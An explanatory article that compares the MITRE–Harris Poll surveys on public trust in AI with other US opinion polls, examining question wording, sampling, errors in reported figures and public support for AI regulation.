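# The MITRE–Harris Poll surveys on AI compared with other US opinion polls

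## What the MITRE–Harris surveys asked and found

The MITRE–Harris surveys on AI trends are two polls that asked American adults how much they trust artificial intelligence, what worries them about it and whether government should regulate it. The Harris Poll, a commercial polling firm, ran both for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research and engineering for the US government. The first took place on November 3–7, 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second on July 13–17, 2023. Between the two, the share of adults who agreed that AI is safe and secure fell from 48% to 39%.

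Several other pollsters, including Pew Research Center, Gallup, YouGov, Monmouth University and the AI Policy Institute, surveyed Americans about AI in the same period. They worded their questions and recruited their respondents differently, and their results often look quite different from MITRE's. Any comparison has to start with what Harris asked and whom it surveyed.

MITRE operates six federally funded research and development centers, which work on areas including national security, aviation, health and cybersecurity. It also has a stake in the subject of the polls because it promotes "AI assurance", its term for a process that gives justified confidence that an AI system works as intended at acceptable risk. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) describes a summit it held on the idea for officials from more than 20 government agencies. When the surveys ask whether industry should invest more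 in AI assurance, the sponsor is asking about its own line of work. This is a reason to read the wording closely, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

### The people behind the surveys

Douglas Robbins, MITRE's vice president for engineering and prototyping, and Rob Jekielek, a managing director at Harris, speak for the surveys in MITRE's press releases. Ozgur Eris ran MITRE's AI work by the time of the second survey, but no source credits him with leading either survey.

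Ozgur Eris has a documented role in work related to the surveys. In May 2023 MITRE announced that Eris, then its chief engineer for AI and autonomy, and his colleague Paul Lehner would lead research on how people and organizations adopt AI-assisted decision making. The research would take place at a new institute under Carnegie Mellon University, with $20 million from the National Science Foundation, and the announcement cited the 48% figure as a sign that it was needed. A month later, the author biographies in MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) listed Eris as managing director of the AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, leading over 200 engineers and scientists. When the second survey came out, he explained AI assurance to the trade magazine Computerworld. MITRE's page *Ozgur Eris, Ph.D* lists four publications as his featured work, none of which is a survey.

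### How Harris reached people and questioned them

Harris ran both surveys as part of Harris On Demand, a regular omnibus survey in which several clients buy space for their own questions. This method is quick (each wave took five days), but the client has little control over what respondents read beforehand. Respondents may answer another client's questions about groceries or politics just before the ones about AI, and these other questions change from one wave to the next.

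Harris surveyed 2,050 adults online for the first poll and 2,063 for the second. Its online respondents come from an opt-in panel of people who have volunteered to take surveys. The main alternative is a probability sample, which a pollster draws at random from a list covering nearly everyone, such as home addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection.

Pollsters weight volunteers' answers to make the sample resemble the country. If the panel has too few young men, each young man's answers count for more. But weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster measures. People who sign up for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't. If that is true within every age group and both sexes, adjusting for age and sex won't correct it, which could bias a poll about trust in AI.

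The best-known results come from agree/disagree items, which state one view and ask how far the respondent agrees. MITRE's headline percentages combine "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" responses. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are shown, a habit called acquiescence. This raises agreement whichever view the statement expresses, so it can increase both the share who agree that AI is safe and secure and the share who agree that deepfakes are a worry.

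### November 2022

MITRE (2023) released the first results in February 2023 as a slide deck. It reported that 48% of adults agreed that "today's AI technologies are safe and secure", and 82% agreed that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". That last phrase matters when comparing the figure with other polls on regulation. In a separate question, 78% were very or somewhat concerned about people using AI for malicious intent.

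MITRE and Harris also asked how comfortable people were with particular uses of AI. Entertainment recommendations on streaming services ranked highest, at 72%, followed by facial recognition on one's own devices at 57% and targeted advertising at 51%. Federal benefits processing and an automated doctor that answers routine questions by chat got 49% each, and driverless rideshare cars came last, at 35%. MITRE interpreted the ranking as showing that trust drops as the stakes rise. That may well be right, but the ranking also follows familiarity. In 2022, many people unlocked a phone with their face every day and had never sat in a driverless car, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

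Comfort differed widely between groups. For driverless rides, 53% of millennials were comfortable, compared with 17% of baby boomers. Democrats were more comfortable than Republicans (43% to 29%), men more than women (41% to 30%), and Black (55%) and Hispanic (47%) respondents more than white respondents (29%). Concern varied less between groups, with 83% of boomers and 70% of Gen Z, the youngest adults, concerned about malicious use.

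Harris also asked about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles the White House had published a month earlier. 28% of adults had heard of it. After respondents read the principles, such as protection from unsafe systems and the chance to opt out and reach a human, around nine in ten called each one important. Principles like these are hard to oppose, and the question mentioned no drawbacks to any of them.

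MITRE also reported the answers of 200 "tech experts", whom Harris surveyed separately in October 2022. These were people who work in technology, follow tech issues, read tech publications, attend tech conferences and belong to tech associations. These criteria don't require any knowledge of AI, so "tech enthusiasts with tech jobs" might be a fairer name. The table compares their answers with the public's from both years. A dash marks an item for which MITRE's 2023 press release gives no overall figure.

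| Statement (% who agree strongly or somewhat) | Public, Nov 2022 | Tech experts, Oct 2022 | Public, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection | 82 | 91 | – |
| I am concerned about deepfakes and other artificial content | 77 | 89 | – |
| The primary purpose of AI is to assist, enhance and empower consumers | 71 | 85 | 64 |
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70 | 92 | 81 |
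| AI is advanced enough for mission-critical defense uses | 54 | 73 | 46 |
| Today's AI technologies are safe and secure | 48 | 66 | 39 |
| I am willing to rely on AI for everyday tasks | 48 | 79 | – |
| I am comfortable with agencies using AI for decisions that affect me | 37 | 65 | – |

MITRE concluded that people who know AI better trust it more, and that education could therefore raise the public's trust. The data only weakly support this. People who go to tech conferences already like technology, so their trust may have come before their knowledge. The experts also agreed more than the public with all eight statements, including the ones about regulation and deepfakes, perhaps because they hold more views on the subject, and perhaps also because they are more willing to click "agree". The survey included only 200 experts, so each of their figures has a margin of error of up to 7 points,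 though most of the gaps between them and the public are wider than that.

### July 2023

By the second survey, ChatGPT and its rivals had been in public use for months. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) led with the drop to 39% in the share of respondents who considered AI "safe and secure". There were also declines in agreement that AI's main purpose is to help consumers, by 7 points, and in confidence in AI for national security, by 8.

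A new question asked whether people were more concerned about AI's risks or more excited about its benefits. 54% were more concerned and 46% were more excited. The two figures add up to 100%, so respondents evidently had to pick one side, whereas Pew's question on the same theme offers a middle answer. Among men, 51% were more excited, compared with 40% of women. The differences by age were much larger, with 62% of millennials and 57% of Gen Z more excited than concerned, compared with 42% of Gen X and 30% of boomers.

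When Harris asked about specific worries, 80% named cyberattacks, 78% identity theft and 74% deceptive political ads. Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* (2023) adds that 66% worried about harm to disadvantaged populations and roughly three-quarters worried about companies harvesting and selling their personal data. Among respondents with jobs, 52% worried that AI would replace them. The most common worries were about crimes people commit using AI, and most adults in 2023 had already encountered some version of these crimes without AI.

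MITRE's release gives support for regulation by generation but not overall. Regulation was favored by 78% of Gen Z, 82% of millennials, 86% of Gen X and 90% of boomers. The unweighted average is 84%, and the true total can't be far from that, so support probably held steady or rose slightly from 82% in 2022.

Support for more industry investment in AI assurance rose from 70% to 81%, the largest change that MITRE reported between the two surveys. The 2022 statement read: "I believe industry should invest more in AI assurance measures to protect the public." Few respondents probably knew what "AI assurance measures" were. The 2023 release defines assurance as measures attesting that an application does what people expect of it "without unacceptable risks, and in the right context at the right time". MITRE did not include the full question in the release, so it is unclear whether respondents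 saw this definition. If they did, some of the 11-point rise may have come from people understanding the question better, and from a definition that makes assurance hard to oppose.

Robbins described the 2023 results as bipartisan, and they were on the one item that the release breaks down by party. 87% of Democrats, 85% of independents and 82% of Republicans supported a "nationwide effort across government, industry, and academia to make AI safe and secure". But Harris asked only about this goal, without specifying how to reach it. When Harris asked about concrete uses of AI in 2022, the parties were 12 to 16 points apart.

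### Whether the fall from 48% to 39% was real

Two samples of the same population will differ a little by luck alone. Under simple random sampling, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 2,050 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 2,063) ≈ 0.0154,

or about 1.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, which is 3.0 points. The observed drop is three times as large.

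Weighting widens the margin because a sample provides less information when some answers count more than others. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. A design effect of 1.5 would increase the margin to 3.7 points, and one of 2 would increase it to 4.3. A 9-point margin would require a design effect of about 9, equivalent to Harris reaching only some 230 people each time. Ordinary weighting does not produce a design effect that large.

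The formula does not cover the error that comes from using volunteers, but much of that error should cancel out in a comparison over time. If the panel makes the public look five points more trusting than it is, both figures are five points too high and the fall is still nine. The same goes for acquiescence, which also can't explain why some statements gained agreement while others lost it. A change in the kind of person who answered, or in the questions that came just before, would not cancel out. Harris used the same product and nearly the same sample size both times, so a nine-point artifact is unlikely but possible. The drop is therefore better supported than either of the two levels, and this poll alone does not firmly establish that 39% of Americans trust AI.

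Respondents' comfort with driverless rideshares changed little, even as they grew more doubtful about AI in general. In 2022, 52% of Gen Z, 53% of millennials, 33% of Gen X and 17% of boomers were comfortable with these rideshares. In July 2023 the figures were 51%, 51%, 32% and 20%.

Jekielek told Computerworld that excitement about generative AI had been overwhelming around the turn of the year, and that months of talk about its dangers and the lack of regulation may then have reduced trust (the story survives in Hi-Network's copy, *With AI, there's a trust gap based on gender, age*). This explanation is plausible, but neither survey tested it.

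### The 2021 baseline

An earlier survey makes it harder to extend the trend between these two surveys backwards. On October 5–7, 2021, Harris questioned 2,037 adults for MITRE on the same omnibus, mostly about competition with China, semiconductors and ransomware. One question, which Harris repeated in 2022, asked how concerned people were about five aspects of AI. MITRE (2022) published the original figures, but MITRE's 2023 slide deck has higher ones for the 2021 survey.

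| % very or somewhat concerned | 2021, as first published | 2021, as restated in 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 75 | 82 | 78 |
| Lack of transparency | 72 | 79 | 69 |
| AI steering autonomous vehicles | 69 | 76 | 64 |
| AI running core infrastructure | 69 | 77 | 63 |
| Creating or expanding social bias | 65 | 73 | 62 |

MITRE did not explain the change, but it can be worked out from the original chart. The chart's four answers, from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned", add up to only 89–91%, so about a tenth of respondents gave none of them. Recalculating the percentages without those respondents produces the restated numbers.

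On the restated figures, concern fell on all five items between 2021 and 2022, by 4 to 14 points. On the original figures, it fell on four items, by 3 to 6 points, while worry about malicious use rose by 3 points. The restated figures are the right ones to use if every 2022 respondent had to choose one of the four answers, and the original figures are right if the 2022 percentages also count people who chose none. It isn't clear from MITRE's deck which was the case. Either way, most of these worries eased in the year before ChatGPT's release, so the surveys don't show a steady rise in distrust.

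Question order may account for some of the easing of concern. The 2021 survey opened with a warning that "China is catching up fast" and put the AI question last, after questions about foreign cyberattacks and ransom payments. In 2022 the AI question followed a set of statements about AI, several of them favorable. People who have just spent several minutes answering questions about hackers are likely to be more worried about malicious software of any kind.

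### Figures that went astray

MITRE's later web page on the project, *AI Trends*, mistakenly gives 39% as the "safe and secure" result of the November 2022 survey. The correct figure is 48%, which appears in the original slide deck, the accompanying MITRE (2023) press release and the first survey's own page, MITRE's *AI Trust Gap*. Further down, *AI Trends* correctly lists 39% as the 2023 result, "down 9 points from November 2022".

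Computerworld seems to have repeated the error on MITRE's page, reporting that in the 2023 poll 39% thought AI was safe and 78% worried about malicious use. The 78% for malicious use comes from the 2022 poll; in 2023, 78% was the figure for identity theft. The story also said that 52% of respondents believed AI would replace their jobs, but that figure is the share of employed people who worried that it would. Axios used the 54% who were more concerned than excited to support a headline about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. MITRE did not report asking that question, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited.

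MITRE was still citing the older figure in June 2024, nine months after announcing the fall to 39%. Its summit report said that 48% of Americans believed AI to be safe and secure, "according to a 2023 Harris poll". The press release for that poll came out in 2023, but Harris had collected the answers in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

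## How question format changed the measured level of trust and concern

In July 2023, 54% of the adults Harris surveyed for MITRE were more concerned than excited about AI, and 46% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, based on a survey that began two weeks later, reported that 52% were more concerned but 10% were more excited.

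### The missing middle answer

Pew asked how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". They could choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". According to Pew Research Center (2026), the order of the two one-sided answers varies between respondents and the equal option always comes last. In the 2023 wave, 36% chose the equal option and 2% gave no answer. Harris evidently offered only the two sides. To turn Pew's result into MITRE's, people have to move as follows:

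10 + 36 = 46% excited

52 + 2 = 54% concerned

Everyone in the middle would have to become "excited", which is hard to believe of people who had just called their feelings equal. If the middle had split evenly, the excited share would have been 28%.

Harris found 62% of millennials more excited than concerned, a higher share than Pew's results allow even if everyone who wasn't more concerned is counted as more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's 2023 results by age. In that survey, 42% of adults under 30 and 48% of those aged 30 to 49 were more concerned, which leaves at most 58% and 52% for every other answer. Millennials were then about 27 to 42, so the age brackets don't line up exactly, but no mix of the two groups would reach 62%.

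Questions about harm and good give a better idea of how the middle splits. Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults by phone, on January 26–30, 2023, what would happen to society if "computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". Of these, 41% expected more harm than good, 9% more good than harm and 46% about equal amounts. The wording treats AI as hypothetical because it dates from at least 1987, when another firm used it. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, a business school in Massachusetts, asks in plainer terms whether AI does more harm, more good or equal amounts. In May 2023, 40% answered more harm, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The two polls used different wordings, and one was by phone and the other online, but when both offered a middle answer, the shares choosing more harm were within a point of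 each other.

Quinnipiac University pollsters ask whether AI "will do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer. In April 2025, 44% chose harm, 38% chose good and 18% gave no opinion (Quinnipiac University, 2026). A month later, Bentley-Gallup (2025) found 31% for harm, 12% for good and 57% for the middle answer. Harm was 13 points higher and good was 26 points higher in the poll without a middle answer. In spring 2026, the differences were 16 and 25 points. People who choose the middle answer seem to lean toward good by between three to two and two to one.

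If Pew's middle group had split the same way, 32–34% would have been counted as excited in 2023. That would close well over half of the gap with MITRE's 46%, leaving 12 to 14 points unexplained. The estimate is rough and probably overstates the effect of format, because Quinnipiac asks about people's own lives. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* describes a late-2024 YouGov survey in which respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves.

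Two possible explanations remain for those 12 to 14 points, Harris's use of a volunteer panel and its question wording. YouGov also polls volunteers, and its survey of registered voters that summer offered a neutral answer. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on the results, gives 62% concerned, about one in five excited and 16% neutral. Even if every neutral voter were counted as excited, the total would be only about 36%. Voters are older than adults in general, which explains some of this, but polling volunteers doesn't seem to produce high excitement by itself. The wording may matter more. Pew asked about the *increased* use of AI, and a person who is happy with today's amount of AI can still dislike having more. MITRE's summary of its own item mentions "potential benefits", which invites people to think of what AI could do at its best.

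Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about excitement and concern separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. In March 2026, 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both.

| Poll | Sample | Negative side (%) | Middle (%) | Positive side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
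| MITRE–Harris, July 2023 | 2,063 adults, opt-in, online | 54 more concerned | none | 46 more excited |
| Pew Research Center, July 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 11,201 adults, probability, online | 52 more concerned | 36 | 10 more excited |
| YouGov in WIOD, summer 2023 | Registered voters, opt-in, online | 62 concerned | 16 | about 20 excited |
| Monmouth University, Jan 26–30, 2023 | 805 adults, probability, phone | 41 more harm | 46 | 9 more good |
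| Gallup, May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 adults, probability, online | 39 more harm | 52 | 9 more good |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults, probability, phone | 55 more harm | none | 34 more good |

MITRE's 54% and Pew's 52% are therefore close mostly by coincidence. If Pew had forced a choice, about 65% of its respondents would probably have said they were concerned, and MITRE's survey would have looked like the more optimistic of the two.

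### Trust in the technology, in companies and in its answers

The ambiguity of the word "trust" makes polls as hard to compare as the differences in answer options do. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers use the word for anything from a system's reliability to confidence in the institutions behind it.

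MITRE's "safe and secure" statement is about the technology, while Gallup's question is about companies: "how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Respondents can answer a lot, some, not much or not at all. Bentley-Gallup put the question to 5,458 adults from a probability panel on May 8–15, 2023, and 79% had little or no trust, according to Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers. A year later, Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* reported 77% among 5,835 adults, with 44% answering "not much" and 33% "not at all". So about 21% trusted businesses with AI in May 2023, and two months later 39% agreed that AI was safe and secure. These results are compatible, since a person may think a chatbot is harmless and still expect an employer to use it badly.

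Much of the distrust that Gallup measures applies to businesses in general. In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, 43% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest and 31% trusted them to use AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 41% in Gallup (2026) and 27%. Trust was below half even when the question did not mention AI, and 12 to 14 points lower when it did.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that trust depended on whom the question named. Americans trusted themselves to use AI by a net 16 points (trust minus distrust), their families by 7 and their friends by 5. AI companies scored minus 14, and news organizations and social media scored lower still. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67%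 distrusted the government.

Even when polls ask about trust in the same thing, the labels on the answer scale can change the result by tens of points. In November 2025, NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults "how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Five percent had a lot of trust and 45% had some, so half expressed at least some trust. Four months later, Quinnipiac University asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI. It put trust at 21%, combining the 3% who answered almost all of the time with the 18% who answered most of the time.

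The two polls reported different levels of trust because they classified the middle answers differently. NORC counted "some trust" as trust, while Quinnipiac counted "only some of the time", which 49% chose, as distrust. If Quinnipiac had counted that answer as trust, it would have reported 70% trust. Someone who believes a chatbot on recipes but not on medicine would fit both pollsters' middle answers. Both polls used probability samples, so self-selected volunteers can't explain the difference.

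### Human extinction

Monmouth University asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In January 2023, 25% were very worried and 30% somewhat worried, up from 16% and 28% in 2015. On April 3, 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined 46% was nine points below Monmouth's total, even though prominent warnings about AI had multiplied between the two polls.

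A threat that could eventually arise is a weaker claim than the end of humanity, so more people can worry about it. People with no view may also account for part of the gap. In YouGov's results, 13% gave a fifth answer, evidently for people who weren't sure. Monmouth's interviewers didn't offer that option, and almost nobody volunteered it. Excluding the 13% raises YouGov's figure from 46% to 53%.

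The percentages are even higher when the question is about belief rather than worry. In the summer 2023 poll of voters that WIOD reported, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, a view people can hold without thinking the threat is likely or near.

YouGov repeated its question later in April 2023 in a changed survey, and the answers hardly changed. 18% were very concerned about extinction from AI, 28% were somewhat concerned, and 10% thought it impossible. YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. Concern is a poor guide to how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be very concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 adults that month and asked separately about worry over AI's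 negative effects and the likelihood of extinction within 10 and 50 years. Its questionnaire drew partly on the MITRE–Harris survey.

### Losing one's own job

MITRE's figure for job worries differs sharply from those in later polls, and in the opposite direction from its figure for excitement. In July 2023, 52% of employed respondents worried that AI would replace them. Quinnipiac University found that 21% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete in April 2025, and 30% in March 2026. MarketingProfs reports that 72% of respondents to YouGov's late-2024 survey were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI.

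Fears of job losses in general have been rising, so it would be odd if personal fears had really halved. If Harris's volunteers were fonder of technology than other people, they should also have been less worried about their jobs. People's tendency to agree with statements could explain the high figure if the item was a statement to agree with, though Harris may also have raised the figure by asking about job loss right after other AI dangers. The MITRE–Harris results aren't consistently more optimistic or more pessimistic than those of the other polls, so no single correction would make them match.

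### Two questions about government in one survey

Comparisons between pollsters always mix the effects of question wording and sampling. The November 2022 MITRE–Harris survey separates the two better because it asked the same 2,050 people two similar questions about government use of AI. Forty-nine percent were comfortable with AI in "federal government benefits processing" (the question gave Social Security, Medicare and veterans' benefits as examples), but only 37% agreed that they were comfortable with agencies using AI for decisions "that directly affect me or my community".

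The 12-point difference is too large to be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 4 points before weighting, even in the worst case, where nobody was comfortable with both. The choice of panel can't explain the difference either, because the panel was the same.

Several parts of the wording differ at once:

- "Processing" sounds like paperwork, whereas "decisions" implies that a machine has the last word.
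- The statement about decisions mentions "me or my community", and the benefits item mentions nobody.
- "Government agencies" could include the police or the tax authorities. The benefits item names programs that pay people money.
- One question had a scale of comfort and the other a scale of agreement, which acquiescence may have inflated, so the true gap may be larger than 12 points.

The change in wording from "processing" to "decisions" is the most interesting explanation, and it fits the wider literature. Biały and colleagues note that people tend to support AI that adds to human capacity and to be more skeptical when it replaces judgment. But the survey can't isolate the effect of that change. The neighboring items also differed. The benefits item shared a list with streaming recommendations and driverless taxis, and government paperwork may seem fairly safe compared with a driverless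 taxi. An experiment could isolate the effect of the wording by randomly assigning half the respondents to see "processing" and half to see "decisions", with everything else the same.

In every generation, fewer people were comfortable with AI in agency decisions than in benefits processing, though the figures come from different years. In 2022, comfort with benefits processing was 57% for Gen Z, 63% for millennials, 47% for Gen X and 36% for boomers. In July 2023, comfort with agency decisions was 47%, 45%, 34% and 24% for the same groups. (MITRE's press release attributes the 24% to millennials, evidently a mistake for boomers.) The 2023 figures average roughly 37%, the same as in 2022, so comfort with agency decisions held steady while agreement that AI is "safe and secure" fell.

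### Whether the 2023 shift lasted

Changes over time are easier to compare across pollsters than levels. The share of Pew respondents who were "more concerned than excited" about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, over nearly the same months as the fall in the MITRE–Harris surveys. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), based on polling with Morning Consult, found that positive views of AI dropped from 48% in 2021 to 38% in July 2023. Since three pollsters using different questions found opinion moving in the same direction, the fall in the MITRE–Harris surveys is unlikely to be a fluke of Harris's omnibus.

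Concern in Pew's surveys was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so the rise happened during 2023. Concern also rose among people who had heard a lot about AI, from 31% to 47%, while their excitement fell from 23% to 15%.

The table follows the questions that pollsters repeated. YouGov's 2023 entry is from April; YouGov measured 43% that November.

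| % of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More excited than concerned (Pew Research Center) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Trust businesses with AI, some or a lot (Bentley-Gallup, Gallup) | – | – | 21 | 23 | 31 | 27 |
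| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, MarketingProfs) | – | – | 46 | 36 | – | – |

The shift on Pew's question lasted, and concern is the same three years later as it was in 2023. Gallup's respondents became less negative about AI's effects for two years, then more negative again. Gallup's 9-point drop between 2023 and 2024 is much larger than the survey's margins of error, so Americans did judge AI's effects more favorably for a while, though they remained just as uneasy about its spread. Perhaps they had begun to find it useful. Worry about extinction seems to have declined over the same period, though the 2024 figure comes from only 1,110 people.

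Attitudes became more negative between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for daily life and from 54% to 64% for education. Some of the increase came from people who previously had no opinion. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs also rose, from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls and from 73% to 79% in Gallup's. Attitudes changed less in NORC's polls during 2025. The share expecting AI to make society worse was 51% in August and 54% in November, a difference within sampling error.

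The later question closest to MITRE's "safe and secure" statement comes from the online pollster Civiqs. Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe and half did not trust it to be helpful. So at most a third trusted it to be safe in August 2025, compared with 39% who agreed with MITRE's statement in 2023. The questions differ too much to call this a further fall, but there is no sign of a recovery.

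### Age, sex and familiarity

Younger adults were more at ease with AI than older adults in every 2023 poll with an age breakdown, including MITRE–Harris. Pew found that 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of those 65 and older. Monmouth found that 46% of 18-to-34-year-olds were worried about AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 61% of people 55 and over.

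By June 2026 that gap had almost closed, with 55% of adults under 30 more concerned than excited, against 59% of the oldest group, according to McClain and Park. On Gallup's question about harm, young adults went from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and they are now more pessimistic than the country as a whole. Their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. MITRE's description of younger generations as embracing AI is out of date, at least regarding their mood. They still trust AI's answers about as much as anyone. In NORC's survey, 55% of adults under 30 had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, the same as those aged 45 to 59, while people aged 30 to 44 had the least, at 42%.

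Differences between men and women have been steadier. Men were 11 points more likely than women to choose excitement in the 2023 MITRE–Harris survey. In 2026, Quinnipiac found that 40% of men and 31% of women were at least somewhat excited. NORC found an 8-point gap in trust in late 2025.

Later polls also complicate MITRE's conclusion that people who know AI better trust it more. NORC found that 80% of daily AI users trusted information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 20% of people who never used it, although people who distrust AI have a reason not to use it. In Quinnipiac University's survey, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than those who knew hardly anything to be excited about it (44% to 12%), but also more likely to be *very* concerned (50% to 31%). A question that makes people choose between excitement and concern can't show that both are higher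 in the same group.

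## What Americans supported when asked about regulation

In 2022 and 2023, more than 80% of Americans agreed with general statements in favor of regulating AI. Support was lower for specific measures. Between 50% and 70% favored a federal agency for AI, and about half favored a legally enforced pause in research.

### Regulation in general

GovAI, a research center on AI governance, used the broadest wording. In *Preliminary survey results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI "requires careful management". *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, gives the result as 91% agreement and 3% disagreement. Few people would oppose careful management, so the result is little evidence of which laws people want. Dreksler and colleagues wrote that policymakers and others still had to work out what kind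 of management or regulation would satisfy the public.

The MITRE–Harris statement from November 2022 was only slightly narrower: "I believe AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection." Of the adults surveyed, 82% agreed. The wording favors agreement in three ways. It gives only one side, so people's tendency to agree with statements they are shown adds to support. It attaches a benefit, which makes disagreeing feel like opposing consumer protection. And it mentions no drawback, regulator or rule, so a person who wants labels on deepfakes and a person who wants a license for every AI developer can both agree. Even someone who would leave regulation to an industry body could agree, because the statement doesn't mention government. MITRE's press release nevertheless described the result as support for "government regulation".

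In July 2023, 85% of respondents supported a "nationwide effort" to make AI safe and secure, and the parties were only five points apart. The same share said companies should share their AI assurance practices before putting AI products on the market. This second proposal is closer to a rule because it sets a deadline, but MITRE mentioned no penalty and no authority to enforce it.

People's tendency to agree with survey statements doesn't seem to explain most of this support. In the same month, Harris polled registered voters for a Harvard research center and made them choose between more regulation of AI and less. According to AI Impacts, 79% chose more. The question had no option for people content with existing rules, but respondents couldn't answer it by simply agreeing. In a May 2023 YouGov poll for The Economist, nearly three-quarters of adults wanted the government to regulate AI somewhat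 or heavily, including 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans. Only 8% wanted no regulation, and 20% weren't sure.

However, people who want regulation may want very little of it. In an April 2023 Ipsos poll, 38% said government should have a major role in overseeing AI, 49% a minor role and 13% none. All of the 87% who wanted some government role could have agreed with MITRE's statement, even though more than half of them wanted only a minor one.

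### A federal agency

In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether people favored a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. It found 55% in favor and 41% opposed, far less support than MITRE had found for regulation two months earlier.

| Poll, 2023 | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | No side chosen (%) | Support among those who chose a side (%) |
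|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January, FDA-like agency | 55 | 41 | 4 | 57 |
| Public First, March, FDA-like agency | 50 | 23 | 27 | 68 |
| Data for Progress, March, dedicated agency | 62 | 27 | 11 | 70 |
| Rethink Priorities, April, FDA-like agency | 70 | 21 | 9 | 77 |
| AI Policy Institute, July, federal agency | 56 | 14 | 30 | 80 |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September, federal agency | 62 | 38 | none | 62 |

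AI Impacts lists results from Public First, a polling and research firm, and Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. The AI Policy Institute's figures come from The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group that, as the title suggests, favors breaking up the power of big technology companies.

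Monmouth and the AI Policy Institute found nearly the same support for a new agency, but opposition was 41% in Monmouth's poll and 14% in the Institute's. The most likely reason is that 30% of the Institute's respondents were unsure, while Monmouth's interviewers accepted "don't know" only when people volunteered it. People with no view may lean toward "oppose" when they have to answer.

Mentioning the FDA can't be the main reason for Monmouth's low figure of 55%, because Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and got 70%. That gap is well beyond Monmouth's margin of error of 5.7 points. Between the two polls, GPT-4 was released and a widely reported call to pause AI development was published. Rethink Priorities also recruited volunteers online, whereas Monmouth phoned a probability sample. These differences complicate the comparison with MITRE too. Naming an agency probably explains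 some of the drop from MITRE's 82% to Monmouth's 55%, but it's unclear from these polls how much.

The effect on the parties is clearer. Monmouth found that 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans supported an agency, a 34-point gap. The gap in Vanderbilt's poll was 22 points (76% to 54%). Both are several times the gap on YouGov's general question or MITRE's question about a "nationwide effort". Many people want AI regulated but doubt that the federal government can do it. In a Fox News phone poll of registered voters in April 2023, 76% called federal regulation of AI very or somewhat important, but only 39% had at least some confidence in the government's ability to regulate it properly.

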